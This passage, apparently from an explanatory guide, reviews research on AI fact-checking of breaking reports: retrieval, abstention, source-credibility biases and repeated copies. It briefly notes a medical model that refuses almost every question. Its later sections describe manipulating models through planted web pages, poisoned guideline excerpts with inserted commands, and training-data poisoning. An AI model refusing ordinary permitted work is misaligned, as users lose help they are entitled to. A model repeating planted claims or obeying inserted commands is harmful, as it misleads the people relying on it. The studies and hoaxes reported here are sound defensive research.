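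In the full AVeriTeC collections, Pavlíček and colleagues counted evidence as complete if the model received a passage from every page the annotators had cited. The model may have received the wrong passage from a cited page, so some of the 20 cases in the last row may be search errors.

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compared nine systems on AVeriTeC and three scientific or climate datasets. The systems ranged from random guessing and simple word statistics to the winner and runner-up of the 2025 AVeriTeC competition. They also tested two of the systems, Meta's open Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using the annotators' evidence instead of the evidence returned by search. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points, and they concluded that retrieval is the main bottleneck.

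The two studies started with evidence of different quality, which explains why this result seems to contradict the finding that nearly all errors came after retrieval. The Llama models began with poor evidence, so better evidence helped them a lot. Pavlíček and colleagues began with nearly perfect evidence, so misjudgements were almost the only errors left. Evidence mattered in their study too, since accuracy on AVeriTeC fell by 29 points when they removed it. Whether retrieval errors or misjudgements are more common depends on how hard the evidence is to find.

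The gain from annotated evidence is probably larger than a better search engine could achieve. In AVeriTeC, that evidence consists of answers from annotators who could already see the verdict, and some answers repeat the fact-checker's conclusion. A search engine returns web pages, where the relevant sentence may be surrounded by others that suggest a different verdict.

A model can also do worse with poor evidence than with none. On ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts about the climate with scientific abstracts, the smaller Llama model was right 53% of the time when it saw only the claim, and 28% when it also saw search results. Adding the 14-point gain from annotated evidence would bring the second figure to about 42%, still below 53%. This estimate is rough because the two comparisons used different keyword methods, but it suggests that the model had trouble using the evidence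 as well as finding it. Usmanova and colleagues report that a frontier commercial model also scored lower with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone.

ClimateCheck is difficult partly because posts and abstracts share few words. The manager has the same problem when a driver texts "big bang, they've shut everything" and the official notice reads "operations suspended". Another problem is that certain wordings in the dataset tend to go with certain verdicts. A program trained on labelled examples learned these patterns and reached 60% by looking only at the words of each claim. A system can therefore score high on such a benchmark without checking any evidence.

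The ranking of systems changed with the subject. Sanctuary, the runner-up in the 2025 competition, had the best average F1 on scientific claims (0.70) but fell to 0.31 on ClimateCheck, below the program that ignored evidence. It gave more correct verdicts on AVeriTeC than the winner (71% against 61%) but placed second because the competition also scored evidence. Buyers should therefore ask for results on reports like their own, and they should ignore small differences. When Usmanova and colleagues had two language models review 40 apparent errors, both marked 38% of them as mistakes in the benchmark or debatable cases. The researchers treat gaps of less than about five points as noise.

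### Whether more searching helps

If the evidence is hard to find, the obvious fix is to search again. Pavlíček and colleagues compared a single search with several more elaborate methods. In one, the model reads the passages from a first search, identifies what is missing and searches for it, at most twice. In another, the model first writes a list of questions and then searches for each. They also tried a search agent.

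None of these methods recovered the accuracy lost in the full collections. The agent scored 4 points higher than a single search on FEVER, 5 lower on FEVER 2.0 and 6 higher on AVeriTeC, but the margin of error for each difference included zero. It needed eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of one. On 714 Wikipedia claims that the researchers had not used before, it scored 1.5 points lower (95% interval from 5.2 lower to 2.1 higher). It also gave the final model complete evidence for fewer claims than the single search did, because it sometimes left out passages it had found.

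Repeated searching for missing facts gained one to four points in a rerun under steadier conditions, but differences that small are hard to separate from chance. When the researchers repeated the single search on the full collections, the final model received the same input for 292 of the 293 claims and still gave a different verdict on 32. It is therefore worth running a check twice to see whether the verdict is stable, but a second "supported" from the same passages adds no new evidence about the airport.

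All the elaborate methods relied on the same 9-billion-parameter model, and a stronger model might search better. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence of this. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 77% of AVeriTeC claims with its own web search, compared with 53% without search. But with search, its accuracy fell from 61% to 56% on a set of health claims and from 49% to 46% on a set of climate claims.

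OpenFC is a small open model, Qwen3-8B, trained to search for evidence and check claims. While another model worked through claims, GPT-5.1 reviewed and corrected its steps. Qwen3-8B learned from the 4,361 runs that reached the right verdict, then practised on harder claims, with rewards for correct verdicts and for avoiding unnecessary searches. OpenFC averaged 70% over six datasets, compared with 51% for the untrained model using the same search tools and 65% for GPT-5.4 using its own search.

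OpenFC's lead over GPT-5.4 comes almost entirely from the three datasets that supplied its training claims, where it averaged about 84% against 74% for GPT-5.4. On the three other datasets, both systems scored 56% to 57%. That is still a good result for a model that an organisation can run on its own computers, without sending confidential reports elsewhere. But a security team could expect the larger gain only if it could train the model on thousands of its own past reports with verdicts.

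### Recognising that the evidence is not enough

Abstaining at the right times is a separate ability from giving correct verdicts. A system can abstain even though the evidence settles the claim, as in the 33 cases above, and an analyst then repeats completed work. It can also give a firm verdict that the evidence does not justify, which is usually more dangerous because nobody has a reason to check again.

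False confidence seems to grow with the amount of related text. In the small Wikipedia collections, the single search gave the correct verdict on 49 of the 65 claims labelled "not enough evidence". Abstaining was easy for 39 of the 65 because those collections contained nothing on the subject. In the full collection, which includes pages on these subjects, the search was correct on only 14, and nearly all the errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether some of these verdicts had good evidence that the annotators had missed, so the drop may overstate the problem. Still, the same error could occur with the airport message. The news item about the market is on the right subject and mentions both facts, so a system could mistake it for evidence of the cause.

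The AVeriTeC competitions showed the same weakness. Most of the leading systems in the first competition did much better on supported and refuted claims than on claims with too little or conflicting evidence. In the second, no system scored above 0.1 on either of those two harder types, according to Pavlíček and colleagues.

The problem persists in stronger models. The table shows recall for each verdict in Wang and colleagues' tests on AVeriTeC. Recall is the share of claims with a given correct verdict that the models labeled correctly.

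| System | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no search | 85% | 50% | 23% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4, own search | 82% | 90% | 20% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search | 66% | 69% | 26% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no search | 81% | 61% | 14% | 11% |
| OpenFC | 75% | 89% | 11% | 26% |

Search nearly doubled GPT-5.4's recall on refuted claims but did not improve its ability to abstain. OpenFC's training gave extra weight to claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence, but the model still recognised only 11% of those with insufficient evidence. However, when it answered "not enough evidence", it was right 57% of the time, up from 9% before the second stage of training. It can also do well on conflicting evidence when it has been trained on many similar claims. It found 68% of the conflicting cases in a dataset of numerical claims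 that supplied much of its training data.

These weaknesses barely lower accuracy on AVeriTeC, where few claims have insufficient or conflicting evidence, but they could lower it a great deal in the first hour of an incident. Suppose that 60% of the claims in a breaking story lack enough evidence, 10% have conflicting evidence, 20% are supported and 10% are refuted. If GPT-5.4 with search had the same recall on each type of claim as it had on AVeriTeC, its accuracy would fall from 77% to about 38%. These proportions are invented and recall would not stay exactly the same, but the example shows why accuracy on settled claims can't be assumed to hold for unsettled ones.

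One approach is to let the system decline hard claims and judge it on the rest. In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, Yang (2026) built an agent on GPT-5.4 that could search the web and academic papers, run code, and answer "uncertain". Yang tested it on 95 claims about science, history, medicine and other subjects. The agent declined 6 and was right on 97.8% of the others. The same model with plain web search answered all 95 and was right on 97.9%.

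These percentages correspond to two errors for each system, although the cautious system answered six fewer claims. Since plain search made only two errors in total, it must have been right on at least four of the six claims that the cautious system declined. This does not show that abstention is useless, because GPT-5.4 was right on 96.8% of these claims without any search, which left very few errors to prevent. Five of the six declined claims rested on what the agent classed as web pages, news or forums, but so did most of the claims it answered.

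Yang also measured calibration, which is how well a system's stated confidence matches its success rate. In a well-calibrated system, about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct. The average gap between confidence and success was about 5 percentage points for the cautious system and 1 point for plain search, but this measure penalises abstaining because it counts every "uncertain" as an error. On the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability and the truth, the cautious system scored 0.039 and plain search 0.021 (lower is better). This score treats each "uncertain" as a probability of 50%, and six such answers alone add 0.016, which is nearly the whole difference between the two systems.

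The manager needs calibration as much as accuracy, because her break-even point for moving staff, about 9% in the earlier example, is a probability. A system doesn't help her decide if the claims it labels "90% confident" are true only half the time. "Not enough evidence" is little better, since it could mean a 5% chance or a 50% one. A short statement of what is missing would be more useful than either, such as "closure confirmed by the airport, no source for the cause".

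### Old claims and new reports

Claims in benchmarks are easier to check than a report that is an hour old, mainly because someone has already checked them. By the time a claim enters AVeriTeC, a fact-checker has investigated it and reached a verdict, and other people may have written about it. Glockner and colleagues, cited by Pavlíček and colleagues, found that in one dataset the evidence for most misinformation claims included material leaked from the fact-check. No fact-check of the airport message exists at ten to three, and the police may not yet know the cause. For a new report, the most common problem is likely to be that nobody has published the evidence, so no search method can find it.

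Researchers can remove some of this advantage. For agents that used their search tools, Wang and colleagues blocked fact-checking sites, pages dated after the claim, and pages without a clear date. These filters make sense in a test, but in live use they could exclude a useful source, such as an undated airport status page. Even a strict date limit doesn't remove what the model learned in training. If a model was trained after an event, its training data may include the outcome, but it can't include an explosion that happened this afternoon.

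The newest claims in any of these tests come from ClaimPlus, a set of 160 that Wang and colleagues drew from a collection dated between November 2023 and January 2025. GPT-5.4 was right on 51% of them from memory and 67% with its own search. Yang used a version of GPT-5.4 from March 2026, when the claims were already over a year old. With search, the model also found every supported claim, but it may have read the published answers, because the researchers don't describe blocking fact-checking sites from its built-in search. Its precision with search was at least 72% for every verdict, which is incompatible with an overall accuracy of 67% unless it gave no valid verdict on some claims.

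None of these studies tested a 2026 frontier model on claims that arose in 2026, let alone within hours of an event, so they cannot show how well the strongest current models would handle the airport message. Their collections also contained no text written to mislead a search engine, except possibly in the tests on the open web, where nobody measured how much there was. Separate studies cover chatbots' answers during unfolding events and the kinds of source that models tend to rely on.

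New reports also differ from benchmark claims because the right verdict can change over time. "The airport is closed" may be false at 14:30, true at 14:50 and false again by 18:00. An airline page that still shows a 15:10 departure seems to conflict with the airport's notice until the manager sees that the airline last updated the page at noon. The system has to show the time of the check and of each source beside its verdict, and repeat the check before her colleagues leave for a later flight.

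## Judging whether a source can be trusted

If the airport announces that it is open and a driver texts that it is closed, the manager has to decide whom to believe. Since a reliable source can still be wrong, intelligence analysts grade the source and the report separately. According to Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), their method, the Admiralty Code, has been in wide use in defence and security since the 1940s. NATO's *AJP-2.1*, a doctrine on intelligence procedures, gives these grades:

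| Letter | Is the source reliable? | Number | Is the report true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely | 1 | Fully credible |
| B | Usually | 2 | Probably |
| C | Fairly | 3 | Possibly |
| D | Not usually | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | No | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Impossible to judge | 6 | Impossible to judge |

A report that is probably true and comes from a usually reliable source gets B2. The letter depends largely on the source's record. In a 2003 NATO standard that Dragos reproduces, an A source is "tried and trusted", while a B source has succeeded before but still leaves some doubt. NATO tells analysts to judge the letter and the number independently. They should also consider whether the source had access to the information. A waiter across the street from the market could see what happened, unlike a ministry spokesman in the capital.

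F and 6 mean that the analyst cannot judge, so they are not the worst grades. A program that turned the letters into scores from one to six would rank a stranger at the market below a source with a record of being wrong. Most people who post in the first minutes of an incident are strangers to the manager, so most would get an F.

A source that is usually right can still be wrong in most of its reports of a rare event. Suppose that out of 1,000 explosions in the manager's city, 10 are attacks and 990 are accidents. In their first statements, the police correctly announce 9 of the 10 attacks, but they also announce an attack after 5% of the accidents, or about 50 times. They are right about 95% of the explosions, which would make them a reliable source by most standards, but only 9 of their about 59 announcements of an attack are correct, or 15%. These figures are invented, but most alerts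 from filters for rare incidents are false for the same reason.

Meanwhile, an account that often spreads rumours posts that a gas cylinder has exploded in a restaurant by the market, with a new photo of the building. The account deserves a D for reliability. But accidents like this are common and the photographer was apparently there, so the report could get a 2 for credibility. In the market story, this post would be true and a police announcement of an attack would be false.

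The manager should still take the police seriously, because 15% is above her break-even point for moving staff, which was about 9% in the earlier example. NATO has a separate list of probability terms for finished assessments, in which "unlikely" means 10% to 40%, so she could be right to act on something an analyst calls unlikely. The credibility grades have no percentages attached. One analyst may use "probably true" for 60% and another for 85%, so she would have to ask what the analyst meant.

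### Which sources language models favour

A language model that reads two conflicting passages usually just gives an answer, and the source names attached to the passages can change that answer. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured this effect in 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used 373 invented people, places, organisations and other entities so that the models could not know the facts from training. They then changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters, to create 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts that were about equally plausible.

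Each model saw the two versions as tables and had to choose between them. The researchers first recorded the probability the model gave to each answer when neither table had a source. Then they attributed the tables to invented sources, such as a civil registry, a newspaper, a social media account or a named person, and recorded the probabilities again. They defined preference as the difference:

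preference for source X over source Y = P(X's answer, sources named) − P(the same answer, no sources named)

For example, a model might give an answer a probability of 50% without sources. If this rises to 65% when a government agency backs the answer and a social media user backs the alternative, the preference for the government is 15 percentage points. "Preference" here means only a shift in probability. Models also tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

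All 13 models favoured a fact with a named source over one marked "No source available", even if the source was a random username. Overall, they ranked governments first, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All the models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Most slightly favoured women, older people and people with academic titles, as well as newspapers from the place in question.

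In the main comparison, the labels did not include a source's past accuracy or its access to the facts, so the models had much less information than an analyst using the Admiralty Code. Anyone can put a government's name on a page, and the models could not check that a civil registry had really written the table. In effect, they favoured text with a government's name on it.

A buyer cannot reliably discover these preferences by asking the model. Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was more credible, without showing them any facts. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and source pair, the stated preference was in the same direction as the actual one but stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction. Two of the larger models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, favoured younger people when they resolved conflicts and older people when asked directly.

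The models also rarely abstained. The researchers repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered", because nobody could know which of two equally plausible facts was right without sources. Seven of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 3%. Only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than 50%, and its average fell from 59% to 46% when the tables had sources. A manager who needs to know that two sources disagree would often get one side's answer instead.

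The test used models from 2024 and 2025, which answered in English with a single letter or number and without reasoning first. Newer models that reason before they answer might weigh sources differently, so a buyer should repeat the test on the model she intends to use.

### When a weak source repeats itself

The preference for official sources turned out to be easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues set a fact from a government agency against one from social media, and then strengthened the social media side in three ways:

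| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference | Source the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two accounts | 34 points | Social media |
| One table naming both accounts | 6 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from one account | 30 points | Social media |

The change was more than five times as large when two accounts each had their own copy of the table as when they shared one, even though the support was the same. One account repeating itself had almost the same effect as two accounts, although a copy adds no evidence. So if a search returns the same rumour in several articles, the rumour could outweigh a single statement from the police.

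The researchers told the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect but in most cases did not restore the original order.

They then trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answers with and without repetition. An unchanged copy of the model served as the teacher. The model in training, the student, saw each conflict both with and without a repeated table, and each time it had to match the probabilities the teacher gave when nothing was repeated. The main stage of training minimised this quantity:

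0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first part keeps the student close to the original model. The second part, which has four times the weight, penalises the student for reacting to repetition.

The student model trained on 1,500 conflicts between newspapers and people. In the final test, the researchers used different entities, with government agencies and social media accounts as the sources, and told the student to consider credibility. When a claim without a source was repeated against a government's claim, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the student's preference for the government fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. Against social media, the effect of repetition fell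 from 33.2 points to 7.2, but the preference for the government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1. The treatment therefore changed how the model ranked sources as well as making the ranking steadier.

This is promising for a model of that size, but the setting was artificial. The researchers acknowledge that deleting the duplicate tables would have worked too. Real articles reword and shorten one another, and it is unknown whether the training would still help in such cases. It may also make the model give real support too little weight. After training, the effect of two accounts with separate tables was closer to that of two accounts sharing a table, which had barely moved the original models. A second witness who really was at the market might count for very little. Because the student learns to match the teacher, it also learns to stick with the government when the government is wrong.

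### Cases where the usual order fails

Suppose a nurse in a rural district reports eleven unexplained deaths with fever, and the health ministry announces that the country has no unusual illness. A system that follows the order above would favour the ministry. That would be sensible for most health questions, because the ministry has laboratories and national figures and the nurse has one clinic. But a government that fears losing trade or tourists has a reason to deny an outbreak.

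Under NATO's doctrine, analysts should consider the motives of the source and of whoever the report is about. Here the ministry is both source and subject, so its denial deserves less weight than a statement from the same officials about an outbreak in another country. A single letter grade for the ministry would hide this difference, so the grade should depend on the subject. In their discussion of ethics, Schuster and colleagues regard trust in institutions as generally good, but note that outside interests can capture institutions and that marginalised people can be more credible than the institutional view. WHO also faces this problem, because it can start with the nurse's report but must then ask the government that may be hiding the outbreak to verify it.

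An early witness who is right has nearly every feature that the models disfavoured. The waiter by the market is an individual with few followers, and at twelve minutes past two nobody has repeated his post. By half past two, several large newspapers may have repeated the story about gunmen. The small preference for local newspapers would not help him. His advantage is that he was in a position to see what happened, so a checking system should look for evidence of that, such as where he was standing, what he could see from there and when he took his photo.

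People take expertise into account. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Schuster and colleagues' own test doesn't show whether language models would do the same, because the people invented for it had no connection with the facts attributed to them.

A fake page that copies an institution's style can gain its credibility without its track record. Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) tested a similar problem with medical guidelines in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*. They wrote 500 realistic hospital cases and gave 21 models two guideline excerpts for each, one authentic and one with a single alteration, such as a wrong dose, a missing drug warning, a fabricated citation or an inserted command to prefer the altered version. The models chose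 the altered excerpt in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions; guessing would give about 50%.

The order of the excerpts influenced the models more than their content did. The models chose whichever excerpt came first about 73% of the time. They were right 82% of the time when the authentic excerpt came first, but only 37% of the time when the altered one did. A fake page at the top of the search results could benefit from the same bias. In two thirds of the wrong choices, the models reported no meaningful difference between the excerpts, even when one lacked a safety warning. Some treated the inserted command as a sign of a standardised procedure.

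Omar and colleagues also report that models chose excerpts with a missing warning 62% of the time and excerpts marked as outdated only 12% of the time. These two rates are uncertain because the counts for the alterations add up to 12,002 decisions, about 1,500 more than the researchers ran. Still, models may plausibly notice an old date more easily than a missing sentence. Three models that reason before answering averaged 71% accuracy, compared with 57% for the others. Reasoning seems to help, but three models are too few to be sure.

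The models in this test could not look up the original guideline or answer "neither", so they had to judge authenticity from the text. The manager can instead open the airport's website from an address she saved last year, or phone the airport. A forger can copy the logo, layout and wording, but would have to break into the real site to put a false notice at that address.

### Text written for AI systems to find

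According to NATO doctrine, intelligence organisations are a primary target for deception. When an organisation uses AI to read the web, a deceiver may only need to publish a page that the AI will find.

In early 2026, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily AI tools repeat false claims. He published an article on his own website ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, and put himself first based on a South Dakota contest he had invented. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says that Google and ChatGPT repeated the claim within 24 hours. The article took him 20 minutes to write, and Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Germain also invented a list of traffic police who were good with hula hoops. When his interviewer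 searched for it during the interview, Google's AI summary named two of the invented officers.

This was one journalist's trial, so it gives no success rate. It was also easy because the fake page had little competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that there was no measurable search interest in hot-dog-eating journalists. An established subject such as the city's airport has thousands of older pages about it. But in the first minutes after an explosion there may be only one or two pages about it, and a false one could dominate the results in the same way.

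A Business Insider journalist tried to take the title from Germain with an article about a later contest, and failed. Germain suspects that his own claim had gained strength from several blog posts and from the BBC article, which repeated the claim while explaining that it was false. If he is right, exposing a hoax can help it spread through AI systems. Google and OpenAI told him that they knew about the problem and were working on it.

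In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team began a longer experiment by inventing an eye condition called bixonimania. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints (research papers that no other scientists have reviewed). In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she lists the clues they left for readers. They gave the main author a name that translates as "the Lying Loser", thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise in the acknowledgements, and wrote in the methods section that the whole paper was made up.

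Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing the invented disease, bixonimania, as a real and relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. Some of these answers were to questions that already named the disease. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light. The experiment shows that claims from a few obviously fake documents can end up in chatbots' medical answers, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary patient would have seen the name.

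Researchers then cited the preprints in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this made the condition look more credible to the chatbots. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that the journal later retracted the paper. NATO's rule on independent grading should prevent a system from giving a claim a high credibility grade just because it appears in a peer-reviewed journal. Futurism reports that ChatGPT called the condition "probably" made up when *Nature* asked about it in 2026, but still described it as real a few days later.

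Planted text can reach a model through its training data or through a live search. Osmanovic Thunström emphasises Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that developers use for training. But the first answers appeared within months of the posts, so live search may explain some of them. The route affects how easy the error is to correct. The preprint server has taken both papers down, which should eventually remove them from search results, but a model that has already learned the name may keep repeating it. NYU Langone describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which putting misinformation into just 0.001% of a model's training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm.

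### False health claims in clinical wording

A genuine document can also contain a false claim. For a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, researchers inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, one note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The researchers asked language models about these claims, as well as health myths from Reddit and claims in 300 short clinical cases written by doctors.

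Overall, the models accepted about 32% of the false information, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* puts the rate at 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for Reddit. It says the test used 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, but Mount Sinai, where the study's leaders work, reports nine models and more than a million prompts.

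Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concludes that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The gap between the notes and Reddit is weak evidence for this, because the claims were different too. Doctors made up the recommendations in the notes, but the Reddit myths were already in circulation, so the models' training data may have included corrections of them.

The researchers also presented the same claims with different justifications, which is a better test of wording. Models agreed with false claims more often when the prompt said a senior clinician had endorsed them. When it said many people supported the claim, acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points. Despite the apparent conflict, this may be compatible with the finding by Schuster and colleagues that popularity makes a source more persuasive. A large readership is a fact about the source, while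 "many people support this" is a well-known bad argument that models may have learned to distrust.

Models varied greatly in how many of the false claims they accepted. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%, while Gemma 3 4B accepted more than 60%. The medical model MediPhi accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything, so buyers should also ask for the refusal rate. Training on medical text did not reliably make models safer.

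Medical Economics (2025) describes a separate test in which researchers gave six models 300 simulated cases containing invented diseases, laboratory values or clinical signs. Without safeguards, the models repeated or elaborated on the invented details in up to 83% of cases. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A security team could run the same check by adding a nonexistent street to an old incident report and seeing whether the AI's summary mentions it.

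Chatbots also give poor health answers when nobody has planted a claim. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an audit in which 49.6% of answers were problematic and 19.6% were highly problematic. The auditors chose subjects that attract misinformation, including cancer, vaccines and stem cells, so the rate for ordinary health questions may be lower.

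### Synthetic images and voices

Suppose the manager receives a video of gunmen at the market, followed by a voice message in which the office guard appears to confirm the attack. Someone could have generated both with AI. Detection software looks for traces of generation or editing, but even a perfect detector couldn't establish whether an attack is happening now. A real video of last year's attack would pass even if it were presented as today's, while a real photo of today's explosion might fail because the photographer had sharpened it with an AI tool.

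She needs to know where and when someone filmed the video. She can compare the shopfronts, weather and shadows with what she knows of the market that afternoon, and look for footage of the same moment from another angle. She can check the voice message more quickly by phoning the guard on the number in the staff directory and asking what he can see from the door.

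## Telling independent confirmation from repetition

By half past two the manager has three reports of an attack on the market. How much stronger this evidence is than a single report depends on how each source got its information. Two reports are independent if, once you know whether the claim is true, seeing one doesn't change the chance of seeing the other. The headline site's report is not independent of the news story, because the site would have reworded that story whether or not there had been an attack.

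In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) distinguish four properties that are easy to confuse: similar text, one report deriving from another, separate gathering of information, and truth. Two articles can have only a paywall notice in common. A reworded story can derive from another without sharing a phrase with it. Two reporters working separately can interview different people and hear the same false rumour. Software can measure how similar two texts are and estimate whether one derives from the other, but the text alone cannot establish whether the information was gathered separately or is true.

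Even reports gathered separately can be independent evidence for one claim but not for another. Suppose two shopkeepers on opposite sides of the market hear the gas cylinder explode, and each texts the manager that a bomb has gone off. They haven't spoken to each other, so their texts together are good evidence of an explosion. The texts are much weaker evidence of a bomb, because both shopkeepers mistook the same sound for one.

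### What another report is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after a report = odds before it × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if the claim is false)

Suppose the manager starts with a 10% chance of an attack, or odds of 1 to 9, and each report is five times as likely to appear if the attack is real as if it isn't. One report raises the odds to 5 to 9, or about 36%. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which gives 125 to 9, or about 93%. If the second and third reports are copies of the first and would have appeared whether or not the attack was real, each multiplies the odds by one, and the chance stays at 36%. An order that makes sense only above 50%, such as closing the office for a week, would therefore be right only if the reports were independent.

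Many reports fall between these extremes. An editor who phones the police before reprinting a story adds some evidence, because she might have dropped the story after the call. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) models such cases as several imperfect messages from one imperfect source. For example, three colleagues might each phone the office guard and pass on what he told them. Suppose the guard is right 93% of the time, and each colleague relays his answer correctly 89% of the time. As before, one colleague's message is about five times as likely if the attack is real as if it is not, and it raises the chance of an attack to 36%. Three messages that agree raise it to about 59%, because all three colleagues are unlikely to have misheard. But even a hundred colleagues could not raise it above 60%, since they would all repeat the guard's mistake if he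 made one.

Circular reporting, also called false confirmation, occurs when a claim seems to have several sources but really has one. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He had invented the laboratories. The Germans passed his statements to the United States but did not let American officers question him before the war. The Silberman–Robb commission, which investigated the failure for the US president, concluded in 2005 that virtually all of the American intelligence on the laboratories came from him. The CIA eventually retracted more than 100 reports based on his information, which had given analysts more detail about his claims but no further reason to believe them.

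### How often news is a copy

Metales and colleagues measured copying in a random sample of 200,000 English-language articles published by 6,877 outlets from 2017 to 2019. Their software split the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping five-word sequences. It linked two articles from different outlets if they shared at least an estimated 60% of their combined distinct sequences. It found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of the articles. Most groups of linked articles covered only two outlets, but 165 covered eleven or more.

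The researchers then classified 150 of the linked pairs:

| Why the two articles matched | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both printed the same news agency story | 52 |
| One owner shared content between its titles | 40 |
| Both licensed the same other content, such as a column | 22 |
| Both reproduced the same press release or statement | 8 |
| One outlet republished the other's article | 1 |
| No real dependence, mostly login pages and other standard text | 27 |

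An AI assistant drafted these labels. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts, and they agreed every time on whether both articles came from the same source. Ignoring lines that recur in many articles raised the share of correct links from 82% to 97% and did not change the 18.9% figure.

The true rate of copying is probably higher. The sample held only about 28% of the archive, so it was missing one article from many pairs, and the software could not detect reworded copies. An analyst also can't find every copy by looking for news agency names, because 71 of the 123 real copies had another explanation. Two local papers with different names and editors may have the same owner.

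### Whether language models count copies

Metales and colleagues tested whether language models treat copies of a report as independent confirmation. They invented people, made false claims about them, such as a place of birth, and attributed the reports to invented news outlets. They then gave the reports to four models and asked whether each claim was true. Llama 3.2 and phi4 are small open models with about 3 and 14 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro are Google models from 2025. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

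| Model | One report | Three copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The models had no way to tell that the claims were false, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. Accepting a single report is therefore not clearly a mistake, since newspapers usually get a person's birthplace right. Becoming more confident after seeing the same text again is a clearer mistake. The increase from one report to three copies was large for Llama 3.2 and phi4, but too small to distinguish from chance for the two Gemini models.

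But models that can only answer "true" or "false" may not show a change in confidence. When they could also answer "unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three copies of it and 100% after three differently worded reports. Varied wording may suggest that several people wrote about the subject, but they could all have been rewriting one story.

Outlet names also affected acceptance. When three copies carried the name of a single outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims, while phi4 still accepted 62%. So putting different outlet names on identical text can make a model more likely to accept a claim. Acceptance fell with ten copies, to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4, though some of phi4's drop came from answers that ran past the length limit.

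Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found a similar effect with different questions. When every document opposed a model's initial answer, rephrased versions of the same evidence changed the answer more often than distinct documents did. One Gemini 2.5 model changed its answer 75.6% of the time with rephrased evidence and 63.7% of the time with distinct documents. With only one or two documents, however, distinct evidence was more effective. Repetition may therefore be most misleading when a search returns many results.

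### Telling the model about the source

Telling the model that the reports share a source helped with only some models. The note had no effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4. It had a weak effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash with three copies, but with ten, the model's acceptance rate fell to 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note most consistently and accepted none of the claims.

This was an overreaction, because three copies from one source should count as much as one report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had accepted 64% of claims backed by a single report. With the note, it also rejected every true claim. It seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than a reason to count the three reports as one. A correct note could therefore lead it to dismiss reports of a real attack because every outlet relied on the same eyewitness.

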